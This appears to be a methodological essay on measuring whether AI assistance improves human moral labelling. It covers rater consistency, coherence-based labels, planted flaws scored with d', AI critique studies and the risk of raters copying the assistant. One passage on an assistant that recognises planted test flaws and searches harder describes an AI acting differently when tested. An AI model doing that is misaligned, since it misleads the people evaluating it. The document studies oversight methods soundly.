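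Raters should see the two versions at least several days apart, with plenty of other posts in between, because a very short gap mostly tests memory. A long gap gives raters more time to change their minds for good reasons, and in the kidney study a person's pattern of choices drifted further as the time between sessions grew. About a week is a reasonable compromise and allows a direct comparison with the 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found.

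A later session without assistance tests whether raters have learned anything. It should use new pairs of posts, because a chatbot's influence on cases people have already discussed with it can last for weeks. If raters who previously had assistance flip on 10% of the new pairs, and raters who never had it flip on 15%, the first group may have learned to read posts better. Or they may have absorbed the assistant's rule of thumb, such as siding with whoever followed the law, which would make their labels just as consistent.

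### Changes of mind

Some flips are improvements, since a rater may think about the tipping post during the week or talk to a friend who works in a kitchen. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled the same texts for techniques of social influence before and after their main work. After that much practice, a changed label can reflect growing skill. The d/2 bound still holds, since one of the two labels is wrong, but the later label may well be the right one.

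A third session helps separate changes of mind from noise. If a rater has a settled view and occasionally departs from it at random, the stray label is equally likely to fall in either of the first two sessions, so about half of the flips between them should reverse in the third. If raters have changed their minds, most of the new labels should last.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong retested 241 of their participants in a third session. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions, by crossing the midpoint of the scale, had 4.9 times the odds of reversing again, and the researchers concluded that the changes did not generally persist. That may be too strong. With an overall reversal rate of 12%, those odds imply that roughly a third of the people who had reversed a judgment later switched back. That is more than if every reversal were a real change of mind, but less than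 the half expected if every reversal were noise. Self-reports better support the researchers' view that reasons explain few of the changes. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions.

Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in how people decide. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions, corrected for chance. Over time, some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others changed without any clear pattern. Models trained on the choices of the least stable participants had error rates 5% to 16% higher than those for stable participants.

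A rater who relies on fewer features may have decided, after reflection, that a patient's drinking shouldn't count, or may have been bored and wanted to finish quickly. The choices look the same in both cases, so researchers need to ask for reasons. Asking is particularly important with assisted raters, who may start to ignore the restaurant staff only because they aren't on the assistant's list.

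### Labels chosen for coherence

If consistency is desirable, an algorithm could search directly for the most consistent labels. Internal coherence maximization does this with a language model and no human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. The algorithm starts by labelling a few examples at random. It then repeatedly labels another example or relabels an old one, and repairs any contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A. It scores the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from the others, with a penalty for contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck on a set of labels that no single change would improve.

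On 2,024 everyday moral claims, the method's labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time with each of four open models. With one small model, Mistral 7B, agreement rose from 67% to 96% on short stories about obvious wrongs, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. The method works only when the model already represents the concept clearly.

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran what was in effect a check with swapped details. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and counted how often a model failed to affirm a group's right. The failure rate was about 12% for the original models and 4% with coherence maximization. Part of this test has the relevance problem described earlier, because it covers whether groups currently have a right as well as the moral question of whether they should. Whether a group currently has a right is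 a matter of fact, and the true answer can differ from group to group.

High agreement with human labels doesn't show that coherence leads to correct moral verdicts. The score's only information about right and wrong is what the model absorbed in training. The algorithm therefore tends to find the view that the model represents most clearly, which on everyday matters is likely to be the common one. The models may also have seen some of the human labels used for comparison, because the datasets were public before the developers trained the models. For the stories, the dataset's makers had also discarded items on which people disagreed, so a post like the one about tipping might have been left out of the test.

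A set of labels that gives no weight to the interests of restaurant staff could still be perfectly coherent across every post about tipping, deliveries and late-night orders, and each label would help to predict the others. Correcting one label would make the set less coherent, so the algorithm might well undo the correction.

These labels are therefore a poor standard for judging assisted raters, especially if the assistant is a similar model. Raters who copied the assistant would match the coherent labels more closely than raters who thought for themselves. A safer use of the algorithm would be to find pairs of human labels that seem to contradict each other and send both posts back to the rater, without suggesting which label to change.

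## Planting flaws and counting what raters catch

When two of a rater's labels conflict, researchers know there is a mistake but not which label contains it. They can know where the mistake is if they plant a flaw, a known defect inserted into a text to see whether raters catch it. For example, an AI answer that says the tipping poster had the food delivered is mistaken whether or not the poster was in the wrong. The flaw gives researchers one correct answer in a task that otherwise has none, so they can score raters on it with and without assistance.

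### Five flaws in one case

Suppose the poster asks a chatbot for its opinion, and raters decide whether the chatbot's answer is acceptable. A clean answer might read:

> You collected the food yourself, so you didn't use a table or a server's time. Somebody packed your order and may rely on tips, but a tip is mainly thanks for table service. You were not in the wrong.

Researchers can then damage it in different ways, one at a time.

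| Flaw | Change to the answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported fact | Say that the poster had the food delivered | The post says the poster collected it |
| Omitted person | Delete the words about whoever packed the order | The answer ignores someone who might have shared the tip |
| Contradiction | Add "Nobody at the restaurant did any work for you" | The answer also says that somebody packed the order |
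| Irrelevant detail treated as decisive | Add "You paid by card, and that settles it" | The method of payment has no bearing on the verdict |
| Principle that does not support the verdict | Replace the remark about table service with "Everyone who does work for you deserves a reward" | The principle points towards the opposite verdict |

A planted flaw should damage something the verdict depends on, because raters may reasonably ignore an error that doesn't affect the verdict. *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of scientific papers with inserted errors, follows this rule. Language models identified each paper's main claims and wrote errors that undermined them, instead of working from a fixed list of error types.

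Researchers should also report each kind of flaw separately. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual mistakes, such as a misstated rule, in correct engineering solutions. Four AI judges recognised at most about a third of the conceptual mistakes as errors. Raters of the tipping answer may also catch most misreported facts but few unsupportive principles, and an average over all five kinds would hide that difference.

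### Flaws in the material and flaws in the assistance

In the chatbot example, the flaw is in the material that raters judge. The assistant tries to help them find it, perhaps by writing a critique of the chatbot's answer. Researchers compare how many flaws raters catch with and without this help.

Researchers can instead plant the flaw in the assistance. Raters judge the original post but are given a list of considerations that includes the false claim that the poster had the food delivered. This tests whether raters notice when their own assistant is wrong. Unassisted raters have nothing to check, so researchers have to compare flawed and clean versions of the same material, or two forms of assistance.

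A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. A fluent critique could help raters find flaws in many chatbot answers but also lead them to accept baseless objections.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

Some raters catch every flaw because they object to everything. Researchers therefore mix flawed texts with clean ones and calculate two rates:

hit rate H = flawed texts the rater objects to / all flawed texts

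false-alarm rate F = clean texts the rater objects to / all clean texts

Signal detection theory combines them. It assumes that every text arouses some degree of suspicion, that flawed texts arouse more on average, and that a rater objects when suspicion passes a personal threshold. The sensitivity index d' is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by flawed and by clean texts, measured in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

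d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a normal score. For example, z(0.40) is −0.25 because 40% of a bell curve lies more than 0.25 standard deviations below its mean. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to object.

Suppose assistance raises hits from 40% to 70% and false alarms from 10% to 40%.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 40% | 70% |
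| False-alarm rate F | 10% | 40% |
| z(H) | −0.25 | 0.52 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.25 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Criterion c | 0.77 | −0.14 |

Raters catch many more flaws with assistance, but d' falls from 1.03 to 0.78. They object more readily and are no better at telling flawed texts from clean ones. If unassisted raters had kept their d' of 1.03 and lowered their threshold until they objected to 40% of clean texts, as the assisted raters did, they would have caught about 78% of the flaws, more than the assisted raters caught.

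Overall accuracy does not show this change, because both groups judge 65% of the texts correctly when half of them are flawed. Flaws are probably rarer in ordinary work, which makes false alarms matter more. If 100 of 1,000 texts were flawed, unassisted raters would object to 40 flawed texts and 90 clean ones, while assisted raters would object to 70 flawed texts and 360 clean ones. Assisted raters would catch 30 more flaws but raise 270 more false alarms, so the assistance is worth having only if missing a flaw does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

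*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a shift of this kind in five AI judges. The judges accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully another model had checked it, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The judges caught at least 99% of the planted errors either way, and d' did not fall. With the account, they rejected more sound recommendations, whereas people usually worry that a confident explanation will make judges accept too much. Human raters may react differently, and none of the tasks was moral.

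If a rater catches every flaw, z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the rates first. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the common adjustment of adding 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of texts, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 / 21, or 97.6%.

Pooling raters can also create a false drop in d'. Suppose half of the raters stay at 40% hits and 10% false alarms with assistance, while the other half start flagging far more texts and reach 94% hits and 70% false alarms. Everyone's d' is still 1.03, but the pooled rates are 67% and 40%, which give a d' of 0.69. These pooled figures look much like the assisted column above. To avoid this error, researchers should give each rater enough texts to calculate d' individually, or use a statistical model that lets thresholds differ between raters.

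Finally, estimates of d' are imprecise. With 200 independent judgments of flawed texts and 200 of clean ones in each group, the 0.25 fall in d' has a margin of error of about 0.39, so it could easily be due to chance. The change in c, from 0.77 to −0.14, is much larger than its margin of error of about 0.19.

Raters should also say what is wrong with a text, since a suspicious rater will object to some flawed texts for bad reasons. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the hits named the requirement that the restaurant had broken. Researchers should report this share next to d' and not use it inside the formula, because a clean text has no planted flaw to name. A clean text may still have a real flaw that the researchers overlooked, so someone has to read the objections to clean texts before counting them as false alarms.

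### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Raters read summaries of stories and articles and wrote down every fault they could find. Some also saw eight critiques by a language model, which they could adopt or edit. In a third of the summaries, the writers had deliberately included a misleading fault that was hard to spot and had recorded what it was.

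Assisted raters found the intended fault 45% of the time and unassisted raters 27%. The writers of the misleading summaries judged all the other criticisms, to check that assisted raters weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote. They considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted raters'. But assisted raters wrote more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. No summary was known to be faultless, so the experiment can't provide a true false-alarm rate or d'.

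In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to catch. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. AI critics caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

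People who started from the AI's critique wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but, as in the invented example, they also reported more trivial or imaginary bugs. They reported fewer of these than the AI did by itself. The researchers did not know what balance between completeness and avoiding such bugs would be best for training.

They also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down answers that a first rater had called flawless about as heavily only 6% of the time. The gap is partly due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

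Neither experiment involved moral content, and the models are long out of date, but the design is still useful. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) continues this work with a collection of annotated errors for testing methods such as critique and debate. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people criticise an AI's critiques as well as its answers. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small model answered 46% correctly. People who criticised its answers reached the right conclusion 53% of the time, and people who criticised its critiques, 56%. The exam had an answer key, so the researchers did not need to plant flaws.

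### Mistakes planted in the assistance

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed some of an AI's scores for educational videos by at least two points on a five-point scale before showing them to experts. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that its scores had been altered.

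The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones, which gives a d' of about 1.13. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They caught overly generous scores somewhat more often than overly harsh ones (51% against 40%). Judging whether a lesson suits its audience is partly subjective, so this task is closer to moral labelling than checking code is. However, one researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have made the AI look more accurate than it was.

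The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. The opening run of correct suggestions probably had a large effect on these results. A study of moral labels should give the AI the same track record that raters would see in ordinary work, because raters who meet a planted flaw on every other post will soon distrust everything it suggests.

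*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) comes closer to moral judgment. It randomised errors in the AI help that people in Germany received when reporting illegal online content, and each person also had one case with correct help. Like moral labelling, deciding whether a post is illegal means applying norms to a messy situation, but the law settles many of the answers.

The Defining Issues Test is also an older precedent with moral content. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* describes and uses the test, which presents moral dilemmas with 12 considerations each and asks people how important each consideration is. Some of the considerations are meaningless, and researchers may exclude people who rate these highly, since they may not be responding to what the items mean. A list of AI-written considerations for the tipping post could likewise include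 a meaningless one that sounds impressive.

### Reversed moral answers

Raters can miss even a flaw that requires no moral insight to spot. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some judged general principles, while others judged current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenter then asked them to read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

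A hidden strip of paper had come off the questionnaire, reversing the meaning of two of the three statements. The participants' ratings stayed the same, so someone who had wanted to forbid the surveillance now appeared to support it. People corrected about 47% of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. The rest went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Independent judges who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers found that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

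People with opinions missed reversals too. The researchers had excluded neutral answers, and the average undetected reversal moved a person's answer 4.4 points along the scale. Even among answers at the very ends of the scale, 31% of reversals went undetected, and people who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than others.

The experiment implies that a rater who misses a planted flaw in an argument doesn't necessarily agree with the argument. A fluent explanation is also poor evidence that the rater thought about the case, because people can produce one for a view they rejected minutes earlier. Hit rates will be well below 100% even for simple flaws, so a low rate with assistance means little without an unassisted baseline.

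Hall and colleagues' trick can also test assisted labelling. An assistant that critiques a draft label often begins by restating it. Researchers could occasionally have the assistant restate "not at fault" as "at fault" and see whether the rater objects. The correct answer is whatever the rater wrote, so the designers don't need to make a moral judgment. People who argue for a reversed view may come to hold it, so the researchers should explain the trick afterwards and discard the labels that follow it.

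Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on the kind of work that AI developers pay for. Fifty online annotators chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected in only 9% of these cases. The content was mostly not moral, and people probably remember a choice between two unfamiliar texts less well than their own opinion on surveillance. Some annotators described the swap in a later questionnaire but had never objected during the task. Raters may therefore need an easy way to object, such as a button marked "this is not what I chose", or the study will count unreported catches as misses.

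### Are planted flaws easier than natural ones?

High hit rates on planted flaws may not carry over to the mistakes that AI makes on its own. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed computer-chip designs. They missed real bugs in 28 of 504 reviews and planted bugs in 9 of 504 reviews of the same designs, probably because a planted bug often changed a single visible symbol, while a model's own bugs sat in code it had written to look right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in automatic checks on database queries. The checks stopped 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had actually produced.

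McAleese and colleagues found the opposite, that inserted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones. But their natural bugs were ones a person had already caught, so the hardest natural bugs were left out. Whether planted flaws are easier to find depends on how cleverly they are planted and which natural flaws they are compared with.

Clumsy wording in planted flaws is avoidable. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) at first inserted sentences that nearly named the flaw, and its automatic detector found every one by matching the phrases. The paper then switched to deleting evidence or rewriting a passage in the style of a genuinely flawed paper. For the tipping answer, this means deleting any mention of the person who packed the order, and not adding "staff are not relevant here".

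A blind test can show whether the planted flaws look natural. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) showed experienced programmers a shuffled mixture of natural and planted bugs, asked which were which, and found no evidence that they could reliably tell. For moral labels, researchers could mix real AI answers that misstate a post with planted misstatements and ask people to sort them. The researchers should also report hit rates on the natural flaws separately, because planted flaws that look natural may still be easier or harder to catch.

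### Moral views behind the flaws

Anyone can check a misreported fact against the post or see a contradiction in the text. The other flaws depend more on the designer's judgment. Someone who thinks a tip is only between customer and server won't see leaving out the person who packed the order as a flaw. If the irrelevant detail were the poster's low income instead of the method of payment, many people would call it relevant. On such flaws, raters who share the designer's outlook will score well, and assistance that teaches this outlook will appear to help.

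Screening the flaws beforehand with a morally mixed group, as with reworded posts, is a partial remedy. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors after screening, partly because experts disagreed about the right score. The surviving flaws will be fairer but less interesting, because screening removes the disputes over relevance that make moral cases hard. No remedy avoids this, so planted flaws mainly test how carefully raters read and reason.

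Raters' own views also affect what they catch. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes a classic experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* reviews similar findings for everyday arguments, which people rate more highly when they agree with the claim. If every planted flaw is in an argument for "not at fault", raters who blame the poster will look better at spotting flaws than the others. Researchers should therefore plant flaws in arguments for both verdicts, as they should with other test items that have known answers, and compare the two hit rates.

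### When the assistant recognises the test

An assistant that notices an odd edit may search that text more thoroughly than it would in ordinary work, which would make assistance look more helpful than it is. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with size, so today's much stronger models may well be better at it.

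This problem mainly affects flaws in the material. When the flaw is in the assistance, researchers can edit the text after the assistant has written it, so the assistant never sees the change. For flaws in the material, they can ask a strong model to tell planted flaws from natural ones, then replace the planted ones it identifies. The comparison texts need natural flaws because a model could tell an altered text from a clean one just by finding the flaw.

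Another warning sign is an assistant that goes straight to the planted flaw. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and put it at the top of its list in 68. The planted flaws may have been the most serious problems there. But if an assistant lists planted flaws first and equally serious natural ones halfway down, the test is probably too easy to recognise. An assistant may still recognise the test even if these checks find no sign of it.

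### From caught flaws to labels

A bad argument can have a correct conclusion. The principle that everyone who does work deserves a reward doesn't support "not at fault", but the poster may still have done nothing wrong. A rater who spots the flaw and switches to "at fault" for that reason alone has made a new mistake. Researchers should ask raters separately whether the explanation is flawed and what the verdict on the post should be.

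Raters may also notice a flaw without changing their label. In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Keeping one's own score is often the right response to a bad suggestion, so the 21% doesn't show that the experts failed to act on what they noticed. The 17% suggests that they rarely acted on good suggestions either.

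The effect on labels is easiest to measure with a misreported fact, because a verdict on the real post shouldn't depend on a false statement about it. Suppose 60% of raters choose "not at fault" after reading the clean answer, but only 42% do after reading one that falsely says the poster had the food delivered, perhaps because they think drivers deserve tips. Two other groups read the same answers with an AI critique, and 60% and 54% of them, respectively, choose "not at fault". The critique therefore reduces the drop from 18 points to 6. With 400 raters in each of the four groups, the margin of error on this 12-point improvement is about 10 points.

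Unlike a hit rate, this result is about the labels themselves. It shows that the critique protects them from one kind of mistake, whichever verdict is right.

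## Reading the measurements together

A study that runs all of these tests will rarely get consistent results. For example, assistance can help raters catch flaws while many of their labels still depend on which side the assistant takes. A single combined score would hide that conflict. It is more useful to list the possible explanations, work out what pattern to expect under each, and see which ones fit the results.

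### Four explanations for a gain

When assisted labels look better on some measures, the raters may be judging better. They may also be copying the assistant, or have become quicker to object to anything they read. Or they may have adopted the panel's outlook, for instance because the assistant reasons like a philosopher and the panel consists of philosophers.

| Measure | Better judgment | Copying the assistant | Greater readiness to object | Conformity to the panel's outlook |
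|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, all posts | Usually rises | Rises | Could go either way | Rises |
| Kappa among posts with the same AI verdict | Usually rises | Falls | Could go either way | Rises |
| Panel's choice on disputed posts | Favours assisted labels | Favours assisted labels if the AI often agrees with the panel | Roughly even, unless the panel is strict too | Favours assisted labels |
| Extra flips caused by rewording | Fall | Fall if the AI's verdict stays the same | Little change | Little change |
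| Planted flaws | More hits, no more false alarms | Hits and false alarms follow the AI's critique | More hits and more false alarms | More hits, mainly on flaws that depend on the panel's outlook |
| Reversing the assistant's side | Labels move more for strong reasons than for weak ones | Labels move a lot, even without reasons | Labels move little | Labels move little if both cases reflect the panel's outlook |

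These are tendencies, and more than one explanation can be true at once. Kappa across all posts is the least informative row because it tends to rise under three of the four explanations.

### Results that separate the explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a further test strengthens a conclusion when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests left standing. One of his examples is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. Brown suspected that their unusual shape was the cause, so he tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. He then tried powdered minerals, and their movement ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were nearly identical, but each ruled out an explanation that testing more pollen from the first plant could not have.

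By the same logic, researchers who suspect copying gain little from a second agreement statistic, because copying raises that one too. The table gives the most useful result for each pair of explanations.

| Explanations to separate | Most useful result |
|---|---|
| Better judgment or copying | How far labels move when the assistant reverses its verdict and gives weak reasons or none |
| Better judgment or readiness to object | Sensitivity (d'), which takes false alarms into account |
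| Better judgment or conformity to the panel | The verdicts of a second panel with a different outlook |
| Copying or readiness to object | Whether labels change direction when the assistant changes sides |
| Copying or conformity to the panel | Assisted labels on posts where the AI and the panel disagree |
| Readiness to object or conformity to the panel | False alarms on texts that the panel considers sound |

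Scoring against a second set of experts' labels can change the result a great deal. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. Assistance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when the researchers scored the students against labels from the same public collection that supplied the AI's training labels. An independent panel of one radiologist and two trainees judged 23 of the images too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, accuracy against the panel's labels rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

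Most of that difference came from leaving out the ambiguous images, where the panel could not say what the right answer was. By the collection's labels, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 points on those images and by only 2.5 on the rest. The panel's members also agreed poorly with one another at first (kappa was 0.18), so the study can't show which standard is closer to the truth.

The same reasoning applies to a single doubtful label. Yang and colleagues show that when reviewers share a bias towards an existing label, asking for a new label can sometimes reveal a problem that further reviews would miss. In simulations of such cases, their method lowered the expected cost of errors and checks by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with one that tracked correctness and bias separately. Similarly, when measures conflict in a whole study, researchers should choose the next test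 by how well it would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

### A worked study

In a hypothetical study, two groups of raters label the same 400 posts, and the assisted group reads an AI-written case for one verdict on each post. In a separate task, both groups look for planted flaws in AI answers, and the assisted group also sees an AI critique.

| Measure | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
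| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Disputed posts on which a blind panel prefers the group's label | 30 of 80 | 50 of 80 |
| Flips under new wording | 20% | 12% |
| Flips under identical wording | 8% | 8% |
| Planted flaws caught | 40% | 62% |
| False alarms on clean texts | 10% | 14% |
| Movement of labels when the assistant changes sides | Not applicable | 25 points |

The planted flaws give the clearest evidence of improvement. Assisted raters object more often, but that explains only part of the increase in flaws caught. If unassisted raters had only lowered their threshold until they matched the assisted group's 14% false-alarm rate, they would have caught about 48% of the flaws. The assisted raters caught 62%, and d' rose from 1.03 to 1.39. With 400 judgments of flawed texts and 400 of clean ones in each group, the margin of error on this rise of 0.36 is about 0.29, so the rise is unlikely to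 be due to chance. Raters detect flaws better when they have the critique, though the improvement may not persist without it.

The flip rates are also encouraging. With assistance, the effect of new wording falls from 12 percentage points to 4, not counting the 8% of labels that change even under identical wording. Copying could explain some of this if the AI gave the same verdict on both wordings. If raters copied a quarter of its verdicts, on typical posts, flips would fall from 20% to 15% under new wording and from 8% to 6% under identical wording. Flips actually fell further under new wording, to 12%, and did not fall under identical wording. This suggests that assistance did more than give raters something to copy, although the difference between 6% and 8% could easily be due to chance.

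Kappa deserves much less weight because copying could explain almost none of its increase or nearly all of it. In the copying model, if each rater copied the AI's verdict on a different quarter of the posts, kappa would rise only from 0.30 to about 0.34. If they all copied on the same quarter, it would rise to about 0.48. To find out how much copying contributed, the researchers need the steering effect for each post, or kappa among posts with the same AI verdict.

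The panel's preference amounts to a 5-point gain, which would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.03. Raters could also produce a gain this large by simply following the assistant. With a 25-point steering effect, an assistant whose answers match the panel's on 70% of posts would raise an individual rater's agreement with the panel by about 5 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the panel judged majority labels rather than individual ones, but copying is clearly a serious alternative explanation for the gain.

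With 400 labels for each side, the steering effect has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true figure is probably between 18 and 32. If the researchers had set a limit of 10 points in advance, the assistance would clearly fail.

The study has no condition with weak reasons, so it can't rule out that raters were responding sensibly to good arguments. One-sided assistance would be a problem even then, because raters who weigh reasons would have heard only those for one side. Raters who defer to the assistant would accept its verdict even when it is wrong. In both cases, whoever chooses which side the assistant argues also determines many of the labels.

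The raters detect flaws better, but many of their labels still depend on which side the assistant argued, so the project should not adopt one-sided assistance as it stands. Better flaw detection can't offset this steering effect, because catching more misreported facts doesn't make a rater's verdict on the tipping post depend less on which case they read. The project could keep the critique and replace the one-sided case with arguments for both verdicts in random order. It would then have to test the new version on new raters and check whether they favor whichever argument comes last.

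### Convergent and discriminant validity

The invented study has several favourable results, but they are not all equally independent evidence. The classic account of what makes evidence independent is Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which describes reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring something, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports agreement above 0.99 between five runs of one model, which by this definition shows only reliability.

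Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study to show why measures should agree across different methods (convergent validity). Schoolchildren in the study rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The four ratings correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 because they shared a method, and children who liked a classmate probably rated everything about them highly. A word-association test of the same four traits correlated with the matching ratings at only 0.10 to 0.16.

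In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 AI models. The rankings from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, which is a failure of discriminant validity. In one BBQ question, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. It can wrongly answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

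A study of assisted labels can run the same check across its raters. Suppose raters' agreement with the panel correlates at 0.30 with their d' on planted flaws and at 0.60 with how often they side with the AI. The panel score would then be closer to a measure of following the AI than of careful reading. The researchers should calculate the scores from different posts, because if two scores come from the same labels, the same chance errors will affect both.

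Measures count as separate evidence only if their errors have different sources. If two measures are each wrong 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong at once only 4% of the time. If both go wrong whenever raters copy, that figure can be as high as 20%, in which case agreement between the measures adds no evidence. Several measures for moral labels share sources of error.

| Source of error | Results it can distort together |
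|---|---|
| The assistant's text | Kappa, flip rates and, if the AI resembles the panel, agreement with the panel |
| The poster's one-sided story | The raters' labels, the AI's verdict and the panel's verdict |
| Mistakes common to current AI models | The AI's verdict, AI-written flaws, AI-marked explanations and any panel member who consults a chatbot |
| The researchers' moral views | The choice of panel, planted flaws, "irrelevant" rewordings, and "strong" and "weak" arguments |
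| An unusual group of raters | Every result that uses their labels |

AI scoring is probably the easiest of these sources to overlook. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge strongly predicted whether they ranked models alike. After they accounted for this, whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same concept no longer predicted it. If a labelling study has one AI mark raters' explanations and another decide which planted flaws they caught, the two scores may agree because AIs produced both.

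*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017), a paper on research into the causes of disease, recommends that researchers who combine imperfect methods state the likely direction of each method's bias and, ideally, include methods whose biases run in opposite directions. Kappa can be calculated in two ways that meet this condition, because copying the AI's verdict raises kappa across all posts but lowers it among posts with the same AI verdict. If both figures rise, copying alone is a poor explanation. Flaws can likewise be planted in both the material and the assistance. A rater who trusts the assistant completely will catch more flaws in the material if the critique is good, but will miss flaws in the assistance. A rater who does better on both tests is probably reading more carefully.

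Lawlor and colleagues do not count statistical methods as separate evidence if they all depend on the same flawed data. *Triangulation in biomedical research* also warns that methods can agree because of a fault in the data. Kappa, alpha and a Dawid-Skene estimate calculated from the same assisted labels are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Schupbach thinks philosophers have overemphasized independence. Brown's experiments shared nearly every possible source of error, including the liquid and the way he suspended the particles, but each was still worth doing. Independence still determines how much weight the agreement between two measures deserves, but the rival explanations determine which measure to add next. Kappa among posts with the same AI verdict is not independent of ordinary kappa, because both use the same labels, but it is still one of the best available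 checks for copying.

### Decisions to make before collecting data

With this many measures, researchers can nearly always find one that favours assistance. If assistance had no effect and they ran six independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26%. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods deliberately and interpreting their results together. For moral labels, the study plan should also specify how the researchers will decide whether assistance helped.

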